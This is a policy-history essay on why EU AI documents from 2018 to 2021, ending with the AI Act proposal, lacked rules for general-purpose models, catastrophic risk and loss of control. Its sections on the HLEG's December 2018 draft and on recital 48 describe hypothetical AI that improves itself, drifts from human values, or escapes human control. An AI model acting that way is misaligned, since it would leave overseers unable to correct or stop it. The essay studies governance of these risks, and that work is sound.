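# Why EU AI policy before 2022 left out general-purpose models and catastrophic risk

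## What did the EU decide about AI between 2018 and 2021, and what was missing?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The final law contains rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind of model that ChatGPT runs on, and stricter rules for the most capable of them. The 2021 draft contained neither set of rules, and it had no category for catastrophic harm or for AI systems that people can no longer control.

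That draft was the last in a series of documents that began in April 2018. In them, the Commission and its advisers settled on defining risk from AI as harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination) that comes from a particular use of a system. By this definition, a program that sorts job applications is risky because of what an employer does with it. The approach suited the spam filters, tumour detectors and self-driving cars that the Commission had in mind in 2018, but it worked less well for a model that one company trains and thousands of others then build into all sorts of products.

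### How the EU makes a law

In almost every field, only the Commission may propose an EU law. Its draft goes to the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and to the directly elected European Parliament. The AI Act followed the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Each body works out its own amendments, then negotiators from both meet with the Commission in "trilogues" to agree on a single text, which both bodies must adopt. This took three years for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a running summary of the file, dates the Council's position to December 2022, Parliament's to June 2023 and the deal between them to 9 December 2023. Parliament adopted the result in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46, and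 the Council followed in May. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The Commission has a good deal of influence over the law because Parliament and the Council start from its draft, and a category missing from that draft is included only if somebody adds it later.

### From strategy to draft law

None of the five documents that preceded the draft law was legally binding. In October 2017 the leaders of the member states asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI, and on 25 April 2018 it responded with a communication, or policy statement, titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The communication aimed to increase investment and adoption, prepare for changes in work, and establish an ethical and legal framework. Much of the text was about investment. Private investment in AI in 2016 was roughly €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with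 €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and the Commission wanted public and private spending together to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

The list of dangers covered only safety and liability, criminal use or attacks, bias, and discrimination. The Commission said that advanced robots and connected products might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they were first used, but it treated this as a problem for liability law and existing product-safety rules.

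The Commission's picture of the technology probably mattered as much as its list of risks. It explained that AI systems, once they perform well, can help automate decisions "in the same domain", and gave the example of a system that learns from a network's data and then spots attacks on that network. Its example of deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, was an algorithm that studies labelled photographs until it can recognise planes. In both examples, a developer trains a system for one task, which it then performs. This was a fair description of most working AI in early 2018.

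In June 2018 the Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 people from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and policy recommendations for the EU and its governments. The group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. Some critics said the guidelines had no force. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group at the Commission, replied in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. She also wrote that the group disagreed most sharply over whether to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds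 people across most intellectual tasks.

The final version of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment. The well-being requirement has the longest time horizon. It says that AI should benefit "all human beings, including future generations", but concludes from this that systems must be sustainable and environmentally friendly. A checklist gives developers questions for assessing a system against each requirement.

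The HLEG's policy recommendations of 26 June 2019 came closer to law. According to Smuha, they urged the EU to consider binding duties for AI systems that can significantly affect human lives. Developers would have to make these systems traceable and auditable, and the systems would have to be checked in advance. The recommendations were only advice, but the incoming Commission President, Ursula von der Leyen, had her own reason to take them up, as she had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office.

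On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options and invites comment. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the introduction to the 2021 proposal, describes the White Paper's purpose as promoting the uptake of AI while addressing "the risks associated with certain uses of such technology". Most respondents to the consultation favoured regulation. In October 2020 the leaders of the member states called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk, and Parliament passed a resolution that included its own draft regulation. By then the Commission was deciding which uses of AI to regulate and how strictly.

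The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), dated 21 April, aimed to address "risks of specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Most duties applied to high-risk systems. According to a Library of Congress summary (2021), whether a system was high-risk would depend on its intended purpose, meaning the use stated by its provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market. The proposal would not bind anyone until the Council and Parliament adopted it.

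### What language models could do when each document appeared

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In February 2019 OpenAI, an American AI company, announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI at first held back the full version because it feared misuse. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

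The more important change was in how people used GPT-3. A user typed an instruction or a few examples in ordinary language, and the model continued the text. It could translate a sentence, answer a question, summarise a report or write simple computer code without further training for any of these tasks. From June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers send text to the model over the internet and build its replies into their own products. In March 2021, a month before the Commission's proposal, the company reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Anyone could list the risks of the Commission's 2018 plane-recogniser by looking at its one task, but doing the same for GPT-3 meant looking at several hundred uses, most of which OpenAI had not chosen.

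Lawmakers would later call this a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that developers train on broad data, that can perform many tasks and that others can build into many products. "Foundation model" means nearly the same. Researchers at Stanford University coined that term in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, and Parliament used it in its 2023 position. Both terms refer to the trained component, not to the AI system people use, such as a tutoring program or a customer-service assistant with GPT-3 inside. The final Act also distinguishes the two in its definition of a provider, which covers those who develop "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" (*Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

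| Date | Document | Author | Legal force | Language models at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2018 | Strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* | Commission | None; statement of policy | GPT-2 nearly ten months away |
| 18 December 2018 | Draft ethics guidelines | HLEG | None; draft for comment | GPT-2 two months away |
| 8 April 2019 | Final ethics guidelines | HLEG | None; voluntary | GPT-2 announced, full version withheld |
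| 26 June 2019 | Policy and investment recommendations | HLEG | None; advice | GPT-2 announced, full version withheld |
| 19 February 2020 | White Paper | Commission | None; options for consultation | GPT-2 fully released; GPT-3 three months away |
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal for the AI Act | Commission | Draft law, binding only after adoption | GPT-3 in commercial use for ten months |

The last of these documents came out four months before the Stanford report and nineteen months before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and put a language model in front of the general public.

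GPT-3 did not exist in 2018, but the officials who finished the proposal in spring 2021 could have used it as an example. This weakens the common account in which ChatGPT took the EU by surprise. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) calls that account incomplete, because outside groups pointed out a gap in the draft during the public consultation of August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Uuk has a stake in the matter, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that was among those groups, and he contributed to the rules that eventually filled the gap. The dates support him on timing, but they do not show whether the Commission overlooked models like GPT-3 or knew about them and judged that rules on uses would be enough.

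### What had no category

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm so large, or so hard to reverse, that it affects whole societies and not only identifiable individuals. For example, an AI model could help someone start an epidemic. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could lead to a catastrophe, but it doesn't have to. If the owners of a trading program can't switch it off for an hour, they have lost control of it, but they may only lose money.

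The 2021 proposal had no rule or category specifically for general-purpose models, catastrophic risk or loss of control. Several passages did touch on these subjects, mostly in the recitals, which are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain the reasons for its articles but create no duties by themselves.

The European Commission came closest to mentioning general-purpose models in recital 60, where it wrote that suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers and users of AI systems to help them meet their obligations. The Commission evidently knew that companies would build products on models that others had trained. But it listed the suppliers of those models alongside firms that provide network services, and expected them only to help the companies that had the legal duties.

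The recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), also mention large-scale harm. In recital 34 the Commission treated AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because a failure could endanger life and health "at large scale". The AI counts as high-risk here because of its role inside the network. This description does not cover a model that could cause comparable damage from outside, for example by helping an attacker break into the network.

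The proposal's general idea of risk could cover catastrophic harm without a separate category. The Commission wanted the rules to reflect the "intensity and scope" of risks, and for systems that are not part of a product it weighed both the severity of a possible harm and its probability, so an unlikely event with millions of victims could outweigh a common one with few. But under recital 32 a stand-alone system counted as high-risk only if it posed a high risk in light of its intended purpose and if people used it in one of a number of "specifically pre-defined areas", such as education, employment or border control. Severity could help decide which uses belonged on the list, but this approach left out models with no particular intended use, however severe the harm they might cause.

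Recital 48 of the proposal is surprisingly direct about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Under it, high-risk systems should, "where appropriate", have built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to their human operator. This applied to systems for sorting job applications or scoring exams, because those uses were on the proposal's high-risk list, but not to a far more capable model whose provider had not stated a listed use for it.

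## Where did advanced AI appear in EU documents, and what became of it?

EU institutions had discussed machines more capable than people before the Commission wrote its 2018 strategy. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that asked the Commission for civil-law rules on robots. In one recital, Parliament acknowledged that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the first draft in 2016, thought this could happen within a few decades. She warned that people who had not prepared for it might lose control of their own creation and even put the survival of the species at risk. Parliament cut her warning from the resolution, and the rules it requested dealt mainly with liability, insurance and a register of robots.

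In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel of academics that advises the Commission, published a statement on AI and robotics with nine principles, starting with human dignity. The statement borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons, which holds that people, not computers, should ultimately stay in control so that somebody remains morally responsible for what happens. This rule is about who should decide, and it assumes that people are still able to. According to Smuha, the statement was the first theoretical input the HLEG received, at its opening meeting in June 2018.

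For the other text, Parliament's research service asked four researchers *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* and published their essays under that title. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, treated runaway superintelligence as a myth. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford, argued for conditional optimism. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warned against optimism that depends on ignoring the risks, and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global charter for AI. The essays expressed personal opinions, and Parliament adopted none of them. But Metzinger joined the HLEG three months later, and the same disagreement soon arose there.

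### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) treated advanced AI in more detail than any other document that led up to the AI Act. The first chapter, on the ethical purpose of AI, ended with five "critical concerns". Four were about uses that already existed or were under development: identification without consent, AI that passes for human, citizen scoring, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, in section 5.5, was titled "Potential longer-term concerns".

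The group began that section by stating that all current AI was "domain-specific" and needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets. It also identified longer-term concerns that were "by their very nature speculative". Some of these scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, so anyone who weighs probability and harm together can't dismiss them just because they are unlikely. The group therefore wanted to keep these areas under consideration and "invest resources" in learning more about long-term risks, including "unknown unknowns" and "black swans", meaning rare events with a very large impact. It did not propose any rules for systems that might pose these risks.

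The group gave three examples, each with a footnote. The first was artificial consciousness, which could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and people might have to grant such machines rights. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build it. The second was artificial moral agents, which would make their own judgements about right and wrong and act on them, making it hard to hold people responsible. The third was AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision.

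Footnote 20 warned that a self-improving AGI might develop a more powerful successor, which could then develop another. Even if the designers of the first system had carefully built human values into it, nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same. The system "might lose alignment with human values", in the group's words. This warning did not cover existing systems, including those that gradually improve their internal models by gathering experience. The footnote said that research on self-improving AGI should meet safety conditions and follow the ethics of risk.

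Only the AGI example was about loss of control. The other two were about what people might owe to machines and who is responsible for a machine's decisions. Grouping the three may have weakened the case for the AGI example, because a member who found conscious machines far-fetched could reject the whole section. The footnote also described only one way of losing control, in which a system redesigns itself. A system could also become dangerous because its developers gave it a badly chosen goal at the start.

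The group's view of current AI mattered too. Smuha explained the debate by distinguishing narrow AI, which existed and could perform only a domain-specific task, from AGI, which did not exist. GPT-3 would fit neither description, because it was not limited to one task but was far from matching people at every task. The members were therefore arguing about a hypothetical machine, and could have settled that argument either way without discussing general-purpose models.

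Large-scale harm and human control also came up elsewhere in the draft. The High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that autonomous weapons could lead to an "uncontrollable arms race" and create military situations in which people gave up nearly all control. Under its principle of autonomy, people were to have "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems". The group derived more modest rights from this principle, saying that consumers should be able to know when an AI system is involved, opt out of it and withdraw.

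According to a notice at the top of the list, the members had held "lively discussions" but had not agreed on how far the five areas raised concerns. Section 5.5 had its own notice, which described the section as "highly controversial" among the members. Both notices included a request for public comments.

### What the final version kept

The final guidelines, which the European Commission published on 8 April 2019, keep the heading "Potential longer-term concerns". The one short paragraph under it follows the draft's reasoning but omits all of its examples.

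| | Draft, 18 December 2018 | Final version, 8 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Chapter I, on ethical purpose | Closing section of examples, after the checklist |
| Examples in the main text | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving AGI | None |
| Treatment of AGI | Named in the main text; footnote 20 explains how it could lose alignment with human values | Named only in footnote 76, without an explanation |
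| Record of the disagreement | Notice that the group did not agree | Some members see these as long-term concerns; "many others believe these to be unrealistic" |
| Response | "Invest resources" in reducing ignorance | "Regular assessments" |
| Probability of a black swan | "Not computable using scientific methods" | Possible to estimate, with high uncertainty |

The most serious loss was the draft's explanation of why a self-improving system might become dangerous, which readers could follow and argue with. The final version has only a list of names in a footnote, with a note that many members did not take them seriously. The footnote also changed the balance of the disagreement. In December the group had recorded only that it was divided, but in April it set "some" against "many others".

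Smuha's account helps explain why the paragraph took this form. She wrote that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. The final version keeps what most members accepted in the main text and puts what they disputed in the footnote. This was a reasonable compromise, but it left the EU with a recommendation to assess certain concerns regularly and no agreed description of those concerns.

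The group did not say who should carry out the "regular assessments", how often, or with what money, although the phrase might look like a stronger commitment than "invest resources". It made much firmer arrangements for its checklist for developers. According to the European Commission, organisations could test the checklist from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the group presented a revised version in July 2020.

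The change to the passage on black swans was an improvement. The draft went too far in claiming that science cannot compute the probability of an event so rare that nobody may have observed it. Engineers estimate the chance of reactor accidents that have never happened by combining the failure rates of the parts, and they accept a wide margin of error. If the probability were impossible to compute, a regulator could not weigh it against the severity of the event. The final wording allows such an event to be included in an ordinary risk assessment.

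The section on long-term risks kept its heading and a paragraph in the main text, along with a footnote, but some press coverage exaggerated the cut. In *No red lines*, an article that the research and campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" and that only a hint in a footnote was left.

### How the change came about

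The six-week public consultation did not settle the dispute. Smuha called AGI and artificial moral agents the most blatant case of conflicting comments. Some respondents wanted the concerns in the guidelines and others wanted them out, and the group's members were similarly divided. The group met nine times before it adopted the guidelines, and according to Smuha it was still debating AGI in the last hour of the ninth meeting, held on 18 and 19 March 2019.

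The group's rules gave determined members a good deal of influence. Members were to adopt documents by consensus and vote only if they could not reach it. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. All 52 signed, though according to the first page, not every member necessarily agreed with every sentence. If the group wanted every signature, it had a strong reason to soften any passage that a few members found unacceptable.

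Klöver and Fanta reported that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. They quoted neither member and did not say who had told them about the threats. The only member whose views on the section they reported was Metzinger, who had argued for keeping it. He admitted that the scenarios were very unlikely, but said that this was no reason to ignore them. The report of the threats should therefore count as an allegation, and it may have come from the losing side. It does fit Floridi's 2016 essay for *Aeon*, in which he argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Someone who believes that could object to the section without wanting to protect the AI industry.

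Industry had a large presence in the group. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby associations. They counted only four ethics experts, and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, told them that industry dominated it and that industry representatives had tried to play down the risks of AI.

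The evidence on AGI suggests that the companies were not behind the cut, despite these numbers. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, wrote that disagreements over the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow stakeholder lines. She had some reason to defend the group's work, but Klöver and Fanta had none, and their account supports hers on this point. They were highly critical of industry's influence, yet they named two academics as the people who had threatened to leave.

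The group also included people who knew the subject. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found both the Future of Life Institute and a research centre in Cambridge that studies threats to human survival. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly every large language model since. We can't tell from their membership what either man argued in the meetings, but it is hard to believe that the group overlooked advanced AI because nobody there had heard of the technology or the concerns about it.

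Metzinger also looked for help outside the group. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a blog post written the day after the guidelines came out, Häggström (2019) recalled that he and Metzinger had "collaborated a bit" on text for the guidelines towards the end of the work. None of it reached the final version. Häggström did not say what the text was about, but long-term risk is a likely subject, given their essays for Parliament the year before.

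Metzinger harshly criticised the result in an op-ed for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In the extracts that Häggström quoted, he wrote that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, which reproduces other parts of the op-ed, includes his complaint that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". This overstates the case, because the guidelines still had a paragraph on the subject, but he was right that it no longer offered much useful detail. He also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but objected that the members had produced a good document by leaving out its most difficult parts.

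### The separate dispute over "red lines"

Metzinger was also at the centre of a separate argument in the group, over "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI under any circumstances. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. Klöver and Fanta reported that the two men organised several workshops and that their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. These four correspond to the first four concerns in the December draft.

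In this case, there are reports of industry pressure. Metzinger said that numerous company representatives pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. The final version does not contain the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and Metzinger concluded that it had no non-negotiable principles left.

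His conclusion was too sweeping. Smuha quoted a passage from the final guidelines under which certain fundamental rights are absolute and nobody may balance them against other interests. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not proceed with the system "in that form". This is still weaker than a list of prohibited uses, because each developer decides whether the limit applies.

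The disputes overlapped on loss of control. In his op-ed, Metzinger recalled that the proposed red lines had also covered, in principle, the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control. Loss of control therefore came up in the group's work both as a red line, which would have limited what people may do with existing systems, and in section 5.5, as a question about the distant future. The final guidelines included neither version, but for different reasons. The companies' resistance to red lines doesn't explain why two academics reportedly threatened to leave over AGI.

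### From the recommendations to the White Paper

The group's policy recommendations of June 2019 were the first chance to turn "regular assessments" into a plan. The European Commission's official notice, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, puts their number at 33. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum had co-founded with other members of the group, picked out the 15 most eye-catching. Its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* puts the total at more than 100, presumably because it counts the individual points within each recommendation.

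Red lines reappeared on that list. The group wanted the EU to define them in discussion with stakeholders, ban the mass scoring of individuals, and monitor and restrict autonomous weapons. It also recommended risk-based rules, with a precautionary approach for "specifically risky AI", which could in principle have covered a system whose dangers nobody yet understood well. But ALLAI listed nothing about AGI, long-term risk or the promised assessments. The group may not have dropped these subjects, since ALLAI listed only 15 of more than 100 points and one of its founders had reportedly opposed the original section. Still, the omission suggests that any mention of the assessments was not prominent.

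In the same month, Agence Europe's news report *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* announced the group's final position on "the most controversial issues". It named mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, although AGI had been the most controversial issue three months earlier.

The recommendations may still have formally covered longer-term risks. Smuha wrote that the group asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in its guidelines, and the paragraph on longer-term concerns was one of these. Read literally, the request included risks that many members considered unrealistic, according to the group's own footnote. An official acting on this request would naturally have started with facial recognition or citizen scoring, for which the group had at least described a concrete practice.

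The Commission published its White Paper in February 2020, before the group had finished its work. About two months later, Metzinger and another member, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, responded in Tagesspiegel Background with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They complained that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals and that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They said the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group and had not even sent members a copy, so they learned about it from the press.

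They listed as omissions autonomous weapons, any substantive position on ethics, and the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. Their spring 2020 article did not mention AGI or long-term risk, although Metzinger, the group member who had fought hardest for the subject, had protested its omission a year before.

The two authors liked parts of the White Paper, above all its plan to check certain AI systems before they could go on sale. They objected mainly to how it selected those systems, by economic sector and by a simple division into high and low risk. They wrote that applications "easily begin to drift" from one field into another and that levels of risk change over time. Any system without a clear high-risk label could enter the European market and then cause harm in a field nobody had expected.

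## How did the White Paper and the 2021 proposal decide which AI was risky?

In the White Paper, the European Commission divided the harm AI can do into material and immaterial. Material harm meant injury, illness or death, and damage to property. Immaterial harm meant loss of privacy, limits on freedom of expression, violations of human dignity, and discrimination, for instance in access to jobs. The Commission left the list open, writing that harm could relate to "a wide variety of risks".

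The White Paper gave narrower examples, including an algorithm for predicting reoffending that treated nationals and foreigners differently, facial-analysis programs that made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road. Each system does the job it was built for, but badly or unfairly. The Commission's statement of the main risks mentioned malicious use, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure only in a footnote.

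The Commission was also confident that humans could control AI. It wrote that humans "determine and programme the goals" of an AI system, although the HLEG's draft had warned fourteen months earlier that a self-improving system might not keep the goals its designers gave it. The Commission accepted that a system that learns while in use could produce results nobody had anticipated, but it discussed this mainly as a source of bias and a problem for product-safety law.

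### The White Paper's two-part test

Under the White Paper, an AI application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use involved significant risks. The future law would list every risky sector, and the list would be reviewed periodically. The Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.

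An application in one of these sectors also had to be used in a risky way. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare might well be on the list, but a flaw in the scheduling software would not normally be serious enough to justify new legislation. Regulators could judge a use by its impact on the people affected, including whether it had legal consequences for a person or company, whether it could cause injury, death or significant damage, and whether people could reasonably avoid its effects.

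Some risky uses of AI occur in every sector, including those that are not obviously dangerous. A biased program for sorting job applications can do as much harm at a supermarket chain as in a ministry. The Commission therefore proposed exceptions to its sector test. AI used for recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would always count as high-risk. So would remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) and other intrusive surveillance. The Commission left room for further exceptions to protect consumers. These exceptions were sensible, but they undermined the sector test, because the Commission's clearest examples of high-risk AI had to be exempted from it.

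The German think tank cep approved of limiting binding duties to high-risk applications but found the definition too imprecise to give companies legal certainty. Its reason was that both parts of the test depended on a risk being "significant", and the Commission had not clarified when a risk was.

### The four levels of the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) replaced the two-part test with lists. Companies and authorities no longer had to work out whether a sector or use was significantly risky, because the Commission had already decided.

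| Level | Which AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | Harmful manipulation through subliminal techniques or by exploiting age or disability; social scoring by public authorities; live remote biometric identification by police in public places | A ban, with exceptions for the police |
| High-risk (Articles 6 and 7) | Safety parts of certain regulated products, some products that are themselves AI, and listed uses in eight areas | Requirements and checks before sale, monitoring afterwards |
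| Transparency duties (Article 52) | Systems that interact with people; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; deep fakes | A duty to tell people what they are dealing with |
| The rest | Everything else | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

The Commission's explanatory memorandum lists three levels of risk, because it groups low and minimal risk together. The usual count is four, which separates systems that have only transparency duties from those that have none. A system could also fall under two levels. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to make clear that it was a machine.

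Most of the bans had conditions. Manipulation was banned only if it caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The police could use live identification to search for specific victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious offences. They normally needed prior permission from a court or an independent authority.

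The 2021 proposal dealt with four of the five "critical concerns" in the HLEG's draft of December 2018. It restricted identification without consent, banned the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and required that people be told when they are dealing with AI. It also explicitly excluded systems developed or used only for military purposes, which left out autonomous weapons. It had no rule or exclusion for the fifth item, longer-term concerns.

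### Intended purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) means the use that the provider has in mind for a system, in a particular setting and under particular conditions. That purpose is determined by what the provider writes in the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation.

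Because sales material is included, a company can't avoid the rules just by being vague in its manual. If it describes a program in the manual as a tool for sorting documents, but advertises it in a brochure as a way to find the best candidates for a job, the brochure counts too.

But the definition still depended on what the provider said. The Commission separately defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system had to assess the risks of such misuse and keep them at an acceptable level. However, Article 6, which set out which systems were high-risk, did not take foreseeable misuse into account. A program was therefore not high-risk merely because its provider knew that customers would use it for something dangerous. This would matter a great deal for a general-purpose model,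 whose provider may not state any particular use.

### Two ways to become high-risk

One way the 2021 proposal identified high-risk AI was through product law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system was high-risk if it was a product covered by the EU laws in Annex II, or a safety component of one, and those laws required an independent body to check the product before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The products include machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Software that detects tumours, for example, would qualify if medical-device law required an outside check.

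The 2021 proposal left self-driving cars, one of the White Paper's main examples, to vehicle regulation. Under Article 2(2), the proposal did not apply directly to AI covered by existing EU laws on vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains. Instead, the Commission would have to take the high-risk requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under those laws.

The other way was through Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses in eight areas:

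- biometric identification and categorisation of people
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the listed uses counted as high-risk. In justice, for example, a system that helped a judge interpret the law was high-risk, but one that removed names from published judgments was not. Credit scoring was high-risk unless a small provider built the system for its own use. These distinctions gave companies more certainty than the word "significant" had, and kept routine office software out of the high-risk category.

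According to the memorandum, the Commission had chosen a limited number of systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". This was a reasonable way to decide which companies should bear new costs immediately. But it limited the first list to systems whose dangers people already understood fairly well, so covering newer dangers depended on how easily the Commission could extend the list.

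### How the Commission could extend the list

Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself and that Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. This is much faster than passing a new law. But an addition had to meet two conditions at the same time:

1. The system had to be intended for use in one of the eight existing areas.
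2. It had to pose a risk to health and safety, or to fundamental rights, at least equivalent to the risk from systems already on the list.

Software that sets health insurance prices could probably have met both conditions. Insurance is arguably an essential private service, and an unfair price could keep people from getting treatment. A program that helps chemists design new molecules would not have met both, because chemical research is not one of the eight areas. Somebody could also use that program to design poisons, so the threat to health could be enormous. A trading program that might bring down a stock market is also outside the eight areas, and it might fail the other condition too because the immediate harm is financial. This gap matters less, since the EU has separate rules on algorithmic trading.

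The Commission therefore could not use its quick procedure for a danger outside the listed areas, and would have to propose an amendment to the Act however severe the danger was. The memorandum describes the framework as having "flexible mechanisms" for adapting to new technology, but it was flexible only for new uses in the listed areas, such as schools, workplaces and courts.

Adding a system could be difficult even inside the eight areas. Article 7 gave the Commission eight criteria for deciding whether to add one. Several would favour adding a very dangerous system, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it was easily reversible. Another was whether the system had already caused harm or raised significant concerns, as shown by reports or documented allegations submitted to national authorities. A danger that nobody had reported yet would do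 poorly on this criterion, although it was only one of eight.

The required comparison of risks is also ambiguous. The risk had to be equivalent to or greater than existing ones "in respect of its severity and probability of occurrence". If this means severity and probability combined, a rare disaster could qualify because of its size. If the risk had to match existing ones on each factor separately, few disasters would qualify, because most are less likely than harms such as an unfair exam result. The combined reading seems better, because under recital 32 the original list was based on both factors, but the Commission did not settle the point.

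For AI outside the high-risk category, the Commission relied on other laws. In recital 82 of the 2021 proposal, it described the General Product Safety Directive, the EU's catch-all law for consumer products, as a "safety net" for AI related to products. But the White Paper had called it an open question whether product-safety law covered stand-alone software, apart from a few sectors with explicit rules. It had also said that general safety law applied to products and therefore, in principle, not to services based on AI. The safety net was thus least reliable for software provided as a service over the internet, which is how OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3.

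### An ordinary case: software that screens CVs

The rules worked much better for the kind of AI the Commission had in mind. For example, under the White Paper's exception for recruitment, a program that reads CVs and ranks job candidates would have been high-risk in every sector.

Under the 2021 proposal, the program is high-risk whoever uses it, because its intended purpose is to help select people for jobs, which falls under employment in Annex III. It does none of the things that Article 5 prohibits, and it is not a safety component of a lift or a medical device. The European Commission explained in recital 36 that systems that help select people for jobs can affect careers and livelihoods, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities and others.

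The duties fit this danger well. Suppose the company trained its program on ten years of decisions by managers who mostly hired men. The program may learn to rank women lower. Under Article 10, the company would have to check its data for possible biases and make sure the data were representative. It could process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It would also have to document how the program works, tell employers how accurate it is and how it performs for the groups they will use it on, and design it to log its operation and let a person override its ranking.

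Before selling the program, the company would assess it against these requirements and register it in a public EU database. The employer would have to follow the instructions and monitor the results. If the employer had reason to think the program posed a risk, it would have to stop using the program and tell the company.

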